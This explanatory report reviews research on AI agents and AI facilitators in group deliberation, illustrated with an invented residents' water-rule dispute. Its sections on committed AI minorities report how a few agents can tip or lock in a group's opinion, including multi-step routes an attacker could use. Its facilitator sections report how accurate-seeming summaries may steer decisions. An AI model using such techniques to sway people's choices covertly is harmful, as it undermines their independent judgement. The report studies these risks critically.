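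In a questionnaire after the game, people in the group with 18 AI members agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three. Participants also reviewed nine of their own rounds, guessed whether each partner had been an AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. They rated partners they took for AI about half a point lower on a five-point scale, other things being equal. This is weaker evidence than the labelling experiments, because disliking a description may have led people to guess that it came from an AI. The difference reversed in the group with 18 AI members, which had only six people. Chen and colleagues read the reversal as conformity to what had become the group's norm.

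The players earned money by matching each other's descriptions of a shape, and nobody lost anything if they settled on "triangle" instead of "rabbit". But a resident with a large plot loses water if the group adopts equal hours, and so has a reason to hold out that no player had. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how a group words its rule, and the categories it uses to think about the rule, than to which rule it chooses.

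### How many committed members does it take?

The groups in Chen and colleagues' study started without a convention. But many groups already have a rule, and anyone who wants to replace it must overcome each member's expectation that the others will follow it. Researchers use the term "committed minority" for members who promote an alternative at every opportunity and never switch back.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs, and each typed a name for a pictured face. They gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began entering a different one every time. Players could not tell who the confederates were.

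In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 per cent or more, most players had switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

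Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal value. In their model, people use whichever name they have met most often in their recent interactions. The tipping point is about 24 per cent if people remember 12 interactions, which is close to what the players' choices implied, and 40 per cent if they remember 100. If people like the new option twice as much as the old one, fewer than 10 per cent is enough.

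A later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes the confederates as computer bots, although the original paper does not. If the review is right, the experiment tested very simple artificial members, which needed no arguments to sway the group as long as they never gave way and there were enough of them.

One AI added to five residents would make up 17 per cent of the group, and two would make up 29 per cent. The threshold does not show that the second AI would tip the vote, because the players could not talk, did not know how large their group was, and earned money only by guessing what a stranger would type. It applies when people mainly want to do what others do, such as when they choose which day starts the watering week. It probably applies much less to deciding who should get the water.

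### The same question in groups made up only of AI agents

AI agents can also form conventions among themselves, and the size of the committed minority needed to overturn one varies much more than Centola and colleagues' result might suggest. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar naming game with groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents. Each agent saw its last few interactions and tried to match its next partner. Committed agents needed to make up from 2 to 67 per cent of the group, depending on the model and on which of two names was already established. The share varied because groups favoured some names over others, even where agents tested alone showed no preference. With one model, groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

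In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), the same laboratory extended this to eight competing conventions. The threshold depended on which convention the group started with and which one it was being moved to. In groups running a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took over 63 per cent. Sometimes a group that resisted a direct change could be moved in two steps, through an intermediate convention. Fewer than a tenth of the two-step routes required less total effort than the direct one, but an attacker would need only one such route. Flint and colleagues studied words with nothing at stake. Still, a residents' group that would never accept metering might accept a trial meter on the largest plots, and then compare the next proposal with that trial.

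These thresholds concern agents that refuse to move. The other agents matter as well, because an AI member with no position of its own may simply join the larger side. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested this with two meaningless options. They showed an agent what every other agent in its group currently supported and asked it to choose. The chance of choosing the first option followed one formula for almost all the models:

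P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead, which is the number of its supporters minus the number of the other option's supporters, all divided by the size of the group. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. The constant β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the crowd. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m = 0.2. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random. At β = 1 it chooses the first option about 60 per cent of the time, which matches that option's share of supporters. At β = 3 it does so about 77 per cent of the time, so the lead grows until nearly everyone agrees.

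The more capable models had a stronger majority force. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The force weakened in larger groups for most models, but GPT-4 Turbo could still coordinate in groups of about a thousand. All these models are now old. A version of this research appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

Real options are seldom meaningless, and models have biases about them. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced m in the formula with m + h, where h is the model's own bias towards one side. They fitted the new formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as surveillance against privacy. When the majority force was strong and the bias weak, a group could remain stuck on the side its members would otherwise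 have rejected. Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B always settled on gender self-identification over classification by biological sex if they started evenly divided. If 45 of the 50 started in favour of classification by biological sex, almost all groups stayed there. With renewable energy against fossil fuels, the same model's bias was strong enough to bring every group back to the side it favoured.

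Temporary pressure could have the same lasting effect. The researchers added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured side of the gender question to a group of 50 ordinary ones, waited for opinion to shift, and then removed the 35. Opinion did not shift back. The researchers report that fewer than 10 per cent is enough in some cases, but here the added agents made up 41 per cent of the enlarged group. This lasting shift has the clearest implication for standing rules, because a check of the group's current members would not reveal the agents that caused it.

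All nine models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and the agents saw only a list of positions, with no arguments and no memory of earlier rounds. In an interview for *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo called such a set-up "deliberately minimal". The article also describes an Asch-style experiment in which models judged line lengths perfectly when alone but began to give wrong answers after learning that others had. They conformed more when the prompt called the others scientists or judges than when it called them children or chatbots.

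We can't assume that people in a mixed group would behave like these agents, but the AI members might, and that alone could influence the group. If three of the five residents lean towards meters and the group adds four agents that follow the majority, the two opponents soon face seven supporters instead of three, even though no AI has argued for anything. Such agents would have even more influence if they could vote as a bloc.

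### An AI that lets itself be persuaded

An AI member can also influence people by changing its position in front of them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) recruited 480 people in Japan for a text chat in which an AI agent tried to persuade them to eat more healthily. For three quarters of them, a second AI agent, Yuu, took part as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In two conditions, the researchers scripted Yuu to agree with the persuader in the third of five turns, and in another it never agreed. In some conditions, Yuu and the participant first chatted about a habit such as sleep or exercise to build rapport.

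Participants reported beforehand how they usually ate and afterwards how they would like to eat, both on a five-point scale. The outcome was the change between the two answers. Among those who had chatted with Yuu first, people whose Yuu came to agree changed by 0.63 points more than people whose Yuu did not. Participants' own acceptance, which they rated afterwards for each turn, also jumped when Yuu agreed.

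The comparison with the fourth condition, where the persuader worked alone, does not support the title's suggestion that adding a persuaded AI makes people easier to persuade. People who had befriended a persuaded Yuu changed by about 0.27 of a point more than people who met only the persuader, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the friendly chat, people with a persuaded Yuu changed slightly less than people with no Yuu, though again not significantly. A Yuu that held out clearly reduced the change, by 0.36 of a point compared with the persuader alone. The jump in the third turn may also be partly a recovery, since people with a doubting Yuu had been less accepting in the opening turns than people without one.

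So the experiment gives better evidence that an AI's refusal to be persuaded can make people more resistant than that its change of mind can persuade them. The friendly chat did make a persuaded Yuu 0.43 of a point more effective. Before the conversation began, all participants had also practised judging whether an agent had accepted an argument, which probably drew their attention to what the researchers were varying. Healthy eating is also a private choice that most people already approve of, unlike a rule that will leave some of them with less water.

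To the residents, an AI that doubts the meters for half the meeting and then supports them could seem more open-minded than one that favours them throughout. But Yuu's change of position was written into its instructions before anyone had made an argument, so it was not evidence that the arguments for the meters were good.

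## Can a facilitator presented as neutral change what a group decides?

An AI that chairs the residents' meeting takes no side on meters, so the residents may stop looking for its influence. But a facilitator still chooses which suggestions to repeat and when to ask whether everyone agrees.

### Dividing a real donation

The charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues tested whether choices like these affect the result. Groups of three had $7,200 of real money to divide among nine charities, whose causes ranged from eye care in India to the illegal wildlife trade. Each group held three discussions, each about a different set of three charities. Members privately divided a budget among the three, chatted by text for five minutes, then privately divided it again. The group's decision was the average of its members' final answers. Participants knew that the more closely their group agreed,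 the more weight its decision would carry in the real donation.

The first experiment (204 people) compared three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second experiment (675 people) used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation against no facilitation. The summarising facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. The principles-based facilitator watched for six common problems, such as a silent member or a group that agreed without giving reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both facilitators had instructions that described them as neutral and told them not to introduce ideas. Each group had one discussion under each condition, in random order.

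The main outcome was agreement, measured with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared difference between members' figures for the same charity. Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine figures, whichever charities they refer to. If the members give identical answers, α is 1. If their figures for one charity are no closer together than their figures for different charities, α is about 0. The researchers converted α to a score out of 100, on which an α of 0 becomes 25 and anything below −⅓ becomes 0.

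Three members who choose 70/20/10, 60/20/20 and 60/30/10 score about 95. Three who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 score 0, even though their choices for each charity differ by only one point, because the shares also barely differ from one charity to another. The measure therefore underrates agreement in groups that want a nearly equal split. It also doesn't show which split a group agrees on, so a facilitator could move every member in the same direction without changing the score.

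| Second experiment | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement before discussion | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.4 |
| Median agreement after discussion | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
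| Variance in messages between members | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Neither facilitator significantly raised agreement, but about half of the discussions without a facilitator already ended in a perfect agreement score. The average was lower, at 80.7, because some groups scored very badly. This result is therefore weak evidence about groups that start out in serious conflict.

Participants clearly preferred having a facilitator. Those who said they cared how the money was divided were especially unlikely to prefer having none.

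The largest change in groups' decisions was a 5.5-percentage-point fall in the share given to the Global Fund for Women, about a sixth of its share under an equal three-way split. If all groups had counted equally, the two falls in the table would together have cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 given away in the second experiment.

### How an accurate summary could move a group

After reading the chats, Parisi and colleagues suggested that the facilitators' summaries had turned unusual proposals into anchors. An anchor is a number that pulls people's later judgements towards it, even if they have no good reason to rely on it.

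The process would start when one member proposes a split far from what the others have in mind. In an ordinary chat, the proposal soon scrolls out of sight unless somebody takes it up. A facilitator's summary repeats it in exact figures and gives it as much space as the more typical proposals. The proposal then looks like a serious option, and members who want to settle the matter move their final answers part of the way towards it, although nobody has offered a new argument.

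In an invented exchange, the five residents are setting a daily limit on each household's water. Ana and Ben each suggest 200 litres, Chloe 210, Dev 220, and Eli, who has the largest plot, 400. The AI facilitator writes, "Thank you. Your suggestions run from 200 to 400 litres. Is there a figure in between that you could all accept?" Ben replies, "I suppose 300 would be fair," and the others go along with it.

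The summary was accurate and the facilitator proposed no figure. But the halfway point depends only on the highest and lowest suggestions, so Eli's suggestion counted for half of the result. The middle suggestion was 210 litres and the average was 246. If the facilitator had written "Four of you are close to 210 litres, and Eli would like 400", which is just as accurate, the group would probably have settled on less.

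Something similar may have happened in one of the published chats, about two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One member suggested 40/40/20. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. The third gave no figures. The facilitator, Gemini, mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five messages in a row and asked the members whether they were comfortable with it. All three agreed to it within three minutes of Gemini's opening message, leaving nothing for the orphans. They might have chosen that split anyway, since all of them preferred animals, and Gemini had also asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans.

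In another chat, GPT-5 mini influenced the figures more directly. It opened with three sample splits and gave the label "urgent need" to the one that sent half the money to Sudan. Later it averaged the members' proposals but misread one person's figures, counting 40 per cent for the rainforest charity instead of 20. The correct average was 14/34/52, but it announced 21/34/45 seconds before time ran out. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but the members would have had to redo the sum to notice this one.

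### How strong is the evidence of steering?

The results fit the anchoring explanation only partly, because the largest shift came with the principles-based facilitator, which mainly asked questions, not the summarising one. The researchers list phrases that the facilitators often used in discussions of the women's charity, such as "20 split" and "allocate 50". These phrases suggest that the facilitators repeated people's proposals, but not that the repetition changed anyone's answer.

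Shifts were also larger for charities on which people's answers varied more. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because averages fluctuate more when individual answers vary more. A better test would have the facilitator omit the most unusual proposal from its summaries in a randomly chosen half of the groups.

Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of steering as exploratory, and they chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement. Nine charities and two styles allow 18 comparisons with the unfacilitated discussions, and about one of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The falls for the women's charity had reported p-values below 0.001, so they would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons.

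But those p-values may be too small. Three group members who have just spent five minutes reaching agreement don't provide three independent observations. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages and assumes independent observations. They don't state in the main text or appendix whether each observation was a person or a group, or mention adjusting for people being in the same group.

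Each charity came up once per group, so each comparison involved about 75 groups, or 225 people, per condition. If the researchers treated each person's answer as independent, but members of a group gave nearly identical answers, the test would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of up to 1.7 (the square root of 3). At that maximum, a reported p-value of 0.001 should have been about 0.06. If they averaged each group's answers first, the published figures don't need this correction.

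Both facilitators were compared with the same unfacilitated discussions, so the similar falls in the women's charity's share are only partly independent evidence. If the unfacilitated groups happened to be unusually generous to that charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. The comparison also uses members' final answers without subtracting their initial preferences, so it doesn't correct for chance differences in those preferences.

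The researchers also report that Gemini raised an animal welfare charity's share in the first experiment. That experiment had no unfacilitated discussions, so they must have compared its participants with people from the second. That comparison was not randomized, so Gemini may not have caused the difference.

Neither experiment had a human facilitator, and one who summarised as often might have changed the groups' allocations of money just as much. The evidence gives good reason to suspect that the AI facilitators steered the groups, but the size and cause of the effect remain uncertain.

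### Other experiments with live groups

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) did include human facilitators. Its 1,475 participants worked in groups with five decision-makers to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. As in the hiring task that Córdova and colleagues used, members had to pool their facts to find the best option. Each group had either no help, a single message encouraging members to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions and no facts about the cities.

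Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Yet only 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of groups without help and 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator, and these differences in choice could easily be due to chance. With 70 groups per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. But its results make a gain as large as the 24 percentage points that Córdova and colleagues found very unlikely for this facilitator and task.

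The tasks may explain much of the difference. Unlike in the hiring task, nobody in the city task had an obvious reason to object, because every member's own facts pointed to the same wrong city. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator also played devil's advocate, and it sent a message only when a second AI process judged that one would help. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators' messages.

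Facilitation did raise agreement in the hiring task, where the odds of a unanimous vote were at least four times higher with an AI facilitator. This fits the idea that the charity groups had too little disagreement left for a facilitator to reduce.

A facilitator can also be software that manages a meeting without taking part in the conversation. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a platform they developed at Stanford that manages the speaking queue and agenda and prompts people who have been quiet. They report a trial in Finland that randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings.

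This suggests that software can replace a human moderator without greatly changing how far people's views move, at least if it mostly manages time and turns. But the software and the human could both be influencing the group to a similar degree. The platform also makes some choices about content, because it can privately suggest that a quiet person raise one of the arguments the group has discussed least.

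None of these other experiments tested for shifts towards particular options in a decision with no right answer, so they neither confirm nor contradict the steering result, which matters most for choosing rules.

### Feeling included and being included

Parisi and colleagues say that their facilitators created an "illusion of inclusion". Many participants who preferred a facilitator said that it had made sure everyone was heard, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than without a facilitator. In the first experiment, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 80 per cent of the words in their discussions. Participants sent fewer messages with them than with Claude Haiku, but still preferred them to Haiku.

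The evidence that people felt more included is weaker than the phrase suggests. It comes from participants' written explanations of their preference. The paper calls inclusivity their main reason, which is true only if responses about the two facilitator styles are combined. People who preferred the summarising facilitator mentioned its recaps more often than inclusivity (141 mentions against 90), and people who preferred the principles-based one mentioned its questions more often than inclusivity (134 against 106). When all participants rated how heard they felt, the average was no higher with a facilitator. The paper also reports greater trust in the process, but none of its published survey questions is about trust.

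Counting messages is also a crude way to measure inclusion. If a facilitator repeats a quiet member's only suggestion and the group adopts it, that member has had a lot of influence with one message. So some of the people who felt the facilitator had included everyone may have been right.

Other experiments found different combinations of felt and measured inclusion.

| Experiment | More equal participation with the AI? | Greater feeling of inclusion? |
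|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | No | In some written comments, but not in average ratings |
| Alsobay and colleagues | Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of groups, compared with 39% without help | No |
| Córdova and colleagues | No | No change in ratings of the discussion |
| Vuk and colleagues | No | No, and in one of two experiments people felt they had less opportunity to take part |

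Alsobay and colleagues found that more groups heard from everyone when GPT-4o facilitated, but members did not feel better able to contribute. The statistical evidence for the rise in participation is modest (p = 0.044 across the four conditions). GPT-4o may have raised participation by calling on people individually, which it did in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. Some participants found this useful, while others felt singled out.

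*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) cites both the city and the charity experiments as evidence that a facilitator can make people feel included without making participation more equal, but only the charity experiments fit that description.

### Neutral intention, wording and effect

A facilitator has a neutral intention if neither it nor the people who set it up are trying to bring about a particular result. Its wording is neutral if its messages don't favour any option. Its effect is neutral if it has no influence on the group's decision.

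Designers can fairly easily write rules for neutral wording. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for example, the AI's instructions forbid it to argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise a person's stance, or try to make anyone less extreme. Anyone who can see the messages can check whether the AI has followed these rules. But the facilitator in the invented water discussion would have passed this check, because the rules don't cover which suggestions a summary should emphasise.

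Instructions meant to be neutral can also contain slanted wording. Parisi and colleagues gave their summarising facilitator sample sentences, including "it seems like everyone wants to help people over planet". This sentence was meant to show how to point out common ground. But some charities in the task helped people and others protected nature, so a model that imitated the sentence could have introduced that contrast to a group that hadn't been thinking in those terms. The wording probably doesn't explain why the women's charity lost, since favouring people over the planet would have helped that charity.

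Even a carefully worded summary can give some members' views too much or too little weight. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models' summaries of public opinion tend to under-represent minority positions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes a consensus tool that gave minority positions too much weight after people criticised its first drafts.

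Groups may want a facilitator to influence what they decide. Córdova and colleagues' facilitator favoured no candidate, yet it helped more groups choose the best one. If an AI chair prompts a quiet resident to mention that the well ran dry last August, and the others then vote for a stricter limit, they will probably be glad of the prompt. They would have more reason to object if the chair tended to look for a figure between the extremes, and this gave a larger share to whoever made the most extreme demand.

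Nobody could detect such a habit from a single meeting. But if hundreds of residents' associations used the same AI chair, the habit could push all their rules in the same direction, even if every summary was accurate and nobody intended it.

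## How do AI tools that write consensus statements work, and whose views do they carry?

A consensus tool can write the text that members approve, whereas an AI facilitator influences a rule through the discussion. The best-known consensus tool is the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

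### From private opinions to a group statement

The system mediates between people who never talk to one another. It takes each person's views privately, then proposes a statement they might all accept. In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements.

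1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. The participants read and rank these winners, and the same voting rule picks one.
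6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The software produces revised statements, this time using the critiques as well, and the participants rank those.
8. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Step 4 is a simulated election, so a statement that the group would have liked can lose before anyone has read it.

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings, using a standard formula for choices between two options:

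P(person i prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y)))

Here rᵢ(x) is the model's score for how much person i would agree with statement x. If two statements have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers x is 50 per cent. If x scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73 per cent.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by several of the same researchers, reports that the simulated election increased people's endorsement more than any other part of the system. The specially trained models also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model given only a prompt. Current models are far more capable, so that comparison may no longer hold.

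### Five residents and three drafts

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majorities by the smallest majority in each.

Suppose the AI has drafted three statements for the five residents. "Meters" and "Hours" are the metering and equal-hours rules from before, and "Allowance" gives each household a free basic amount and charges for the rest. The AI predicts these rankings:

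| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Hours | Allowance | Meters |
| Chloe | Allowance | Meters | Hours |
| Dev and Eli | Meters | Allowance | Hours |

Only Chloe puts Allowance first, but it beats Meters 3–2 and Hours 3–2, so it wins.

The residents would not see how easily the result could have changed. If the AI had never drafted Allowance, Meters would have beaten Hours 3–2. If the AI had wrongly predicted that Chloe preferred Meters to Allowance, Meters would have beaten both other statements. Even with correct predictions, a different voting rule that eliminates the statement with the fewest first-place rankings and transfers its votes would have eliminated Allowance and elected Meters.

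If the AI had written two nearly identical versions of Allowance, the Schulze method would have kept them from splitting the vote and letting another statement win. Tessler and colleagues deliberately chose a rule with this property. But the method can leave ties. In the earlier example, where the majorities among rules A, B and C formed a cycle, it eliminates C and leaves A and B tied, so the result depends on how the tool breaks ties.

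### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues' study involved 5,734 adults in the UK. To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and a bonus for each statement of theirs that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

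Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The article's opening summary also lists perceived fairness as an advantage, but in the detailed results the ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the minority's percentage of the group from the majority's. A 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, the score rose by about 8 points on average, roughly the effect of one person switching to the majority in one of every five groups. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

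Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Their groups did not become less divided, so reading other people's views does not explain the change. Much of the effect may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI, propose a common text, because views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

### Whose views the statements carried

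To see how far each statement leaned towards the minority, the researchers used text-comparison software, as Chen and colleagues did, and placed every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then treated each statement's position as a mixture:

statement = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their weight w was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale from 0 (the minority's position) to 1 (the majority's), the average statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64. According to the researchers, the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision takes the objections into account. Participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

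This measure shows which side a text leans towards, but not whose reasons it includes. A statement could be at exactly the right place on the line and still leave out why Ana objects to meters.

Although the revised texts gave the minority extra weight, people's opinions tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Perhaps people find it easier to join a majority that has acknowledged their objections, but the experiments did not test this.

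Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them the groups' views showed some tendency to shift in the same direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 per cent.

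Either good arguments or steering by the tool, which every group used, could have this effect. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards "agree" when their statements were more favourable than the group's middle opinion. The estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they concluded that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect, and the test would miss a lean that was equally strong in every group. A better test would randomly give some groups a tool built on a different model, and others no tool.

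### Maps and sets of statements

On Polis, an online platform that governments in Taiwan and Australia have used, people submit short statements about a question and vote on one another's. Software then groups people who voted alike and produces a report on where the groups agree and differ, without needing an AI to write anything.

Suppose a hundred households used it to discuss their water supply. The report might show that 60 want meters, 40 want equal hours, and there is wide support in both groups for fixing the leaking pipe first. The disagreement stays visible in the participants' own words. But people vote on each statement separately, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* points out that this can miss the reasoning behind their views. The households would still need someone to write the rule.

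Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed choosing a small set of statements that represents everyone's views proportionally. A language model predicts how well any statement would capture a given person's view, and it writes new statements to suit a required number of people.

To choose five statements for a hundred households, the model first writes the statement that 20 households would like best, judged by how satisfied the least satisfied of the 20 would be. The method assigns those 20 households to that statement and repeats the process with the rest.

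If the model does both jobs perfectly, the result has a property called balanced justified representation. Each statement has an equal share of the people assigned to it, and no group of 20 or more people would all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. A minority of 20 households that agree with one another therefore can't be ignored altogether, but the guarantee only ensures that at least one of them is assigned a statement that reaches that level.

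In a trial, 100 people in the United States wrote about abortion policy, and the system produced five statements. The researchers then assigned 100 new people to the statements, 20 to each. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

The length of the statements matters too. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, point out that if nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly split. Their method gives each view a share of the total words that matches its share of the people, so the view of the nine gets nine-tenths. Their guarantee weakens only gradually as the language model makes larger errors. On four sets of opinions, drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion,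 the method outperformed four simpler ones.

A proportional set of statements shows a group what its members think, but the group must still decide what to do. The 20 households would have a statement expressing their view and could still lose the vote on the rule.

### Where the tool's maker has discretion

| Choice | Habermas Machine | Polis | Proportional set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Organiser | Organiser | Organiser |
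| The candidates | AI writes 16 at a time | Participants write them | AI writes new ones from people's opinions |
| Each person's preferences | AI predicts them, then people rank a few finalists | People vote, though few vote on everything | AI predicts them |
| The aggregation rule | Schulze method picks one winner | Software groups similar voters and highlights some statements | A proportionality rule fills a fixed number of places or words |
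| The wording | AI | Participants | AI |

The question a group starts with limits everything that follows. "Should we install meters?" leads to a different set of statements than "How should we save water?" A real group could set its own question, but in the Habermas Machine experiments a language model wrote 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the researchers kept about 5,500 after removing any likely to provoke offensive comments.

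The maker of an AI tool may have the most power over the pool of candidate statements. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that a fair vote among AI-written statements can give the language model a new kind of control over the agenda, because nothing ensures that the selection it wrote is fair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* largely concedes this, saying that the system it describes only prevented exact duplicates and had no special mechanism to make the candidates representative.

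Blair and Larson instead build fairness into the writing. They represent each person by a language model, for instance one prompted with that person's opinion, and search for the text X with the highest value of

W(X) = minᵢ Σₜ β log πᵢ(aₜ)

Here πᵢ(aₜ) is the probability that person i's model gives to the next piece of text, aₜ, given what comes before it, and β is a scaling constant. The sum measures how well the whole text fits person i, and the minimum is the score of the person it fits worst. In their tests, the method produced statements that suited the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine's did. But its results also depend more heavily on the models of the participants, and a person's likelihood of writing a sentence is only a rough guide to whether they would accept it.

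*Habermolt* spreads the authorship more widely. Each person's AI delegate can add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them. The inference could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, which would also have caught the mistake about Chloe. The paper adds that a designer could change the aggregation rule to give minorities more weight. This is a decision about how to share power in the group, and the members might reasonably expect to make it themselves.

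### Do AI summaries lose minority views?

Audits of ordinary AI summaries are less encouraging than the Habermas Machine's results. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated how well an AI summary represented it, among other qualities. The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge, which scored summaries by 18 language models. The earlier finding that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority positions comes from these scores.

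The judge's scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, although the next best model's correlation was about 0.20. Random errors would mostly make it harder to detect a difference in how well summaries represent majority and minority views. But if the judge is worse at recognising minority views in a summary, it could exaggerate that difference.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the extra weight the Habermas Machine gave to minorities. The audit measured how well a summary captured each person's opinion, whereas Tessler and colleagues measured which side a statement leaned towards. The summaries also had no critique round, the stage at which minorities gained extra weight in the Habermas Machine.

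AI summaries can represent people poorly for reasons other than having unpopular views. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates were less faithful to speakers of languages for which AI models have less training material, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official translations. Summaries by Claude models also covered speeches from left-of-centre parties more completely than speeches from other groups. A similar language bias in the residents' meeting could misrepresent someone who wrote in a less common language, even if they agreed with the majority.

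Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a way to measure what a draft leaves out. For each important critique, software finds the most similar clause in the draft and calculates

erasure = Σ importance × (1 − similarity)

If two critiques each have an importance of 1, and their closest clauses have similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, the erasure score is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. Most of the score comes from the second critique, so a person would know to check that one. The score could still miss a distortion, because software that rates similarity may treat "meters are fair" and "meters are unfair" as very similar.

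### Can participants game the tools?
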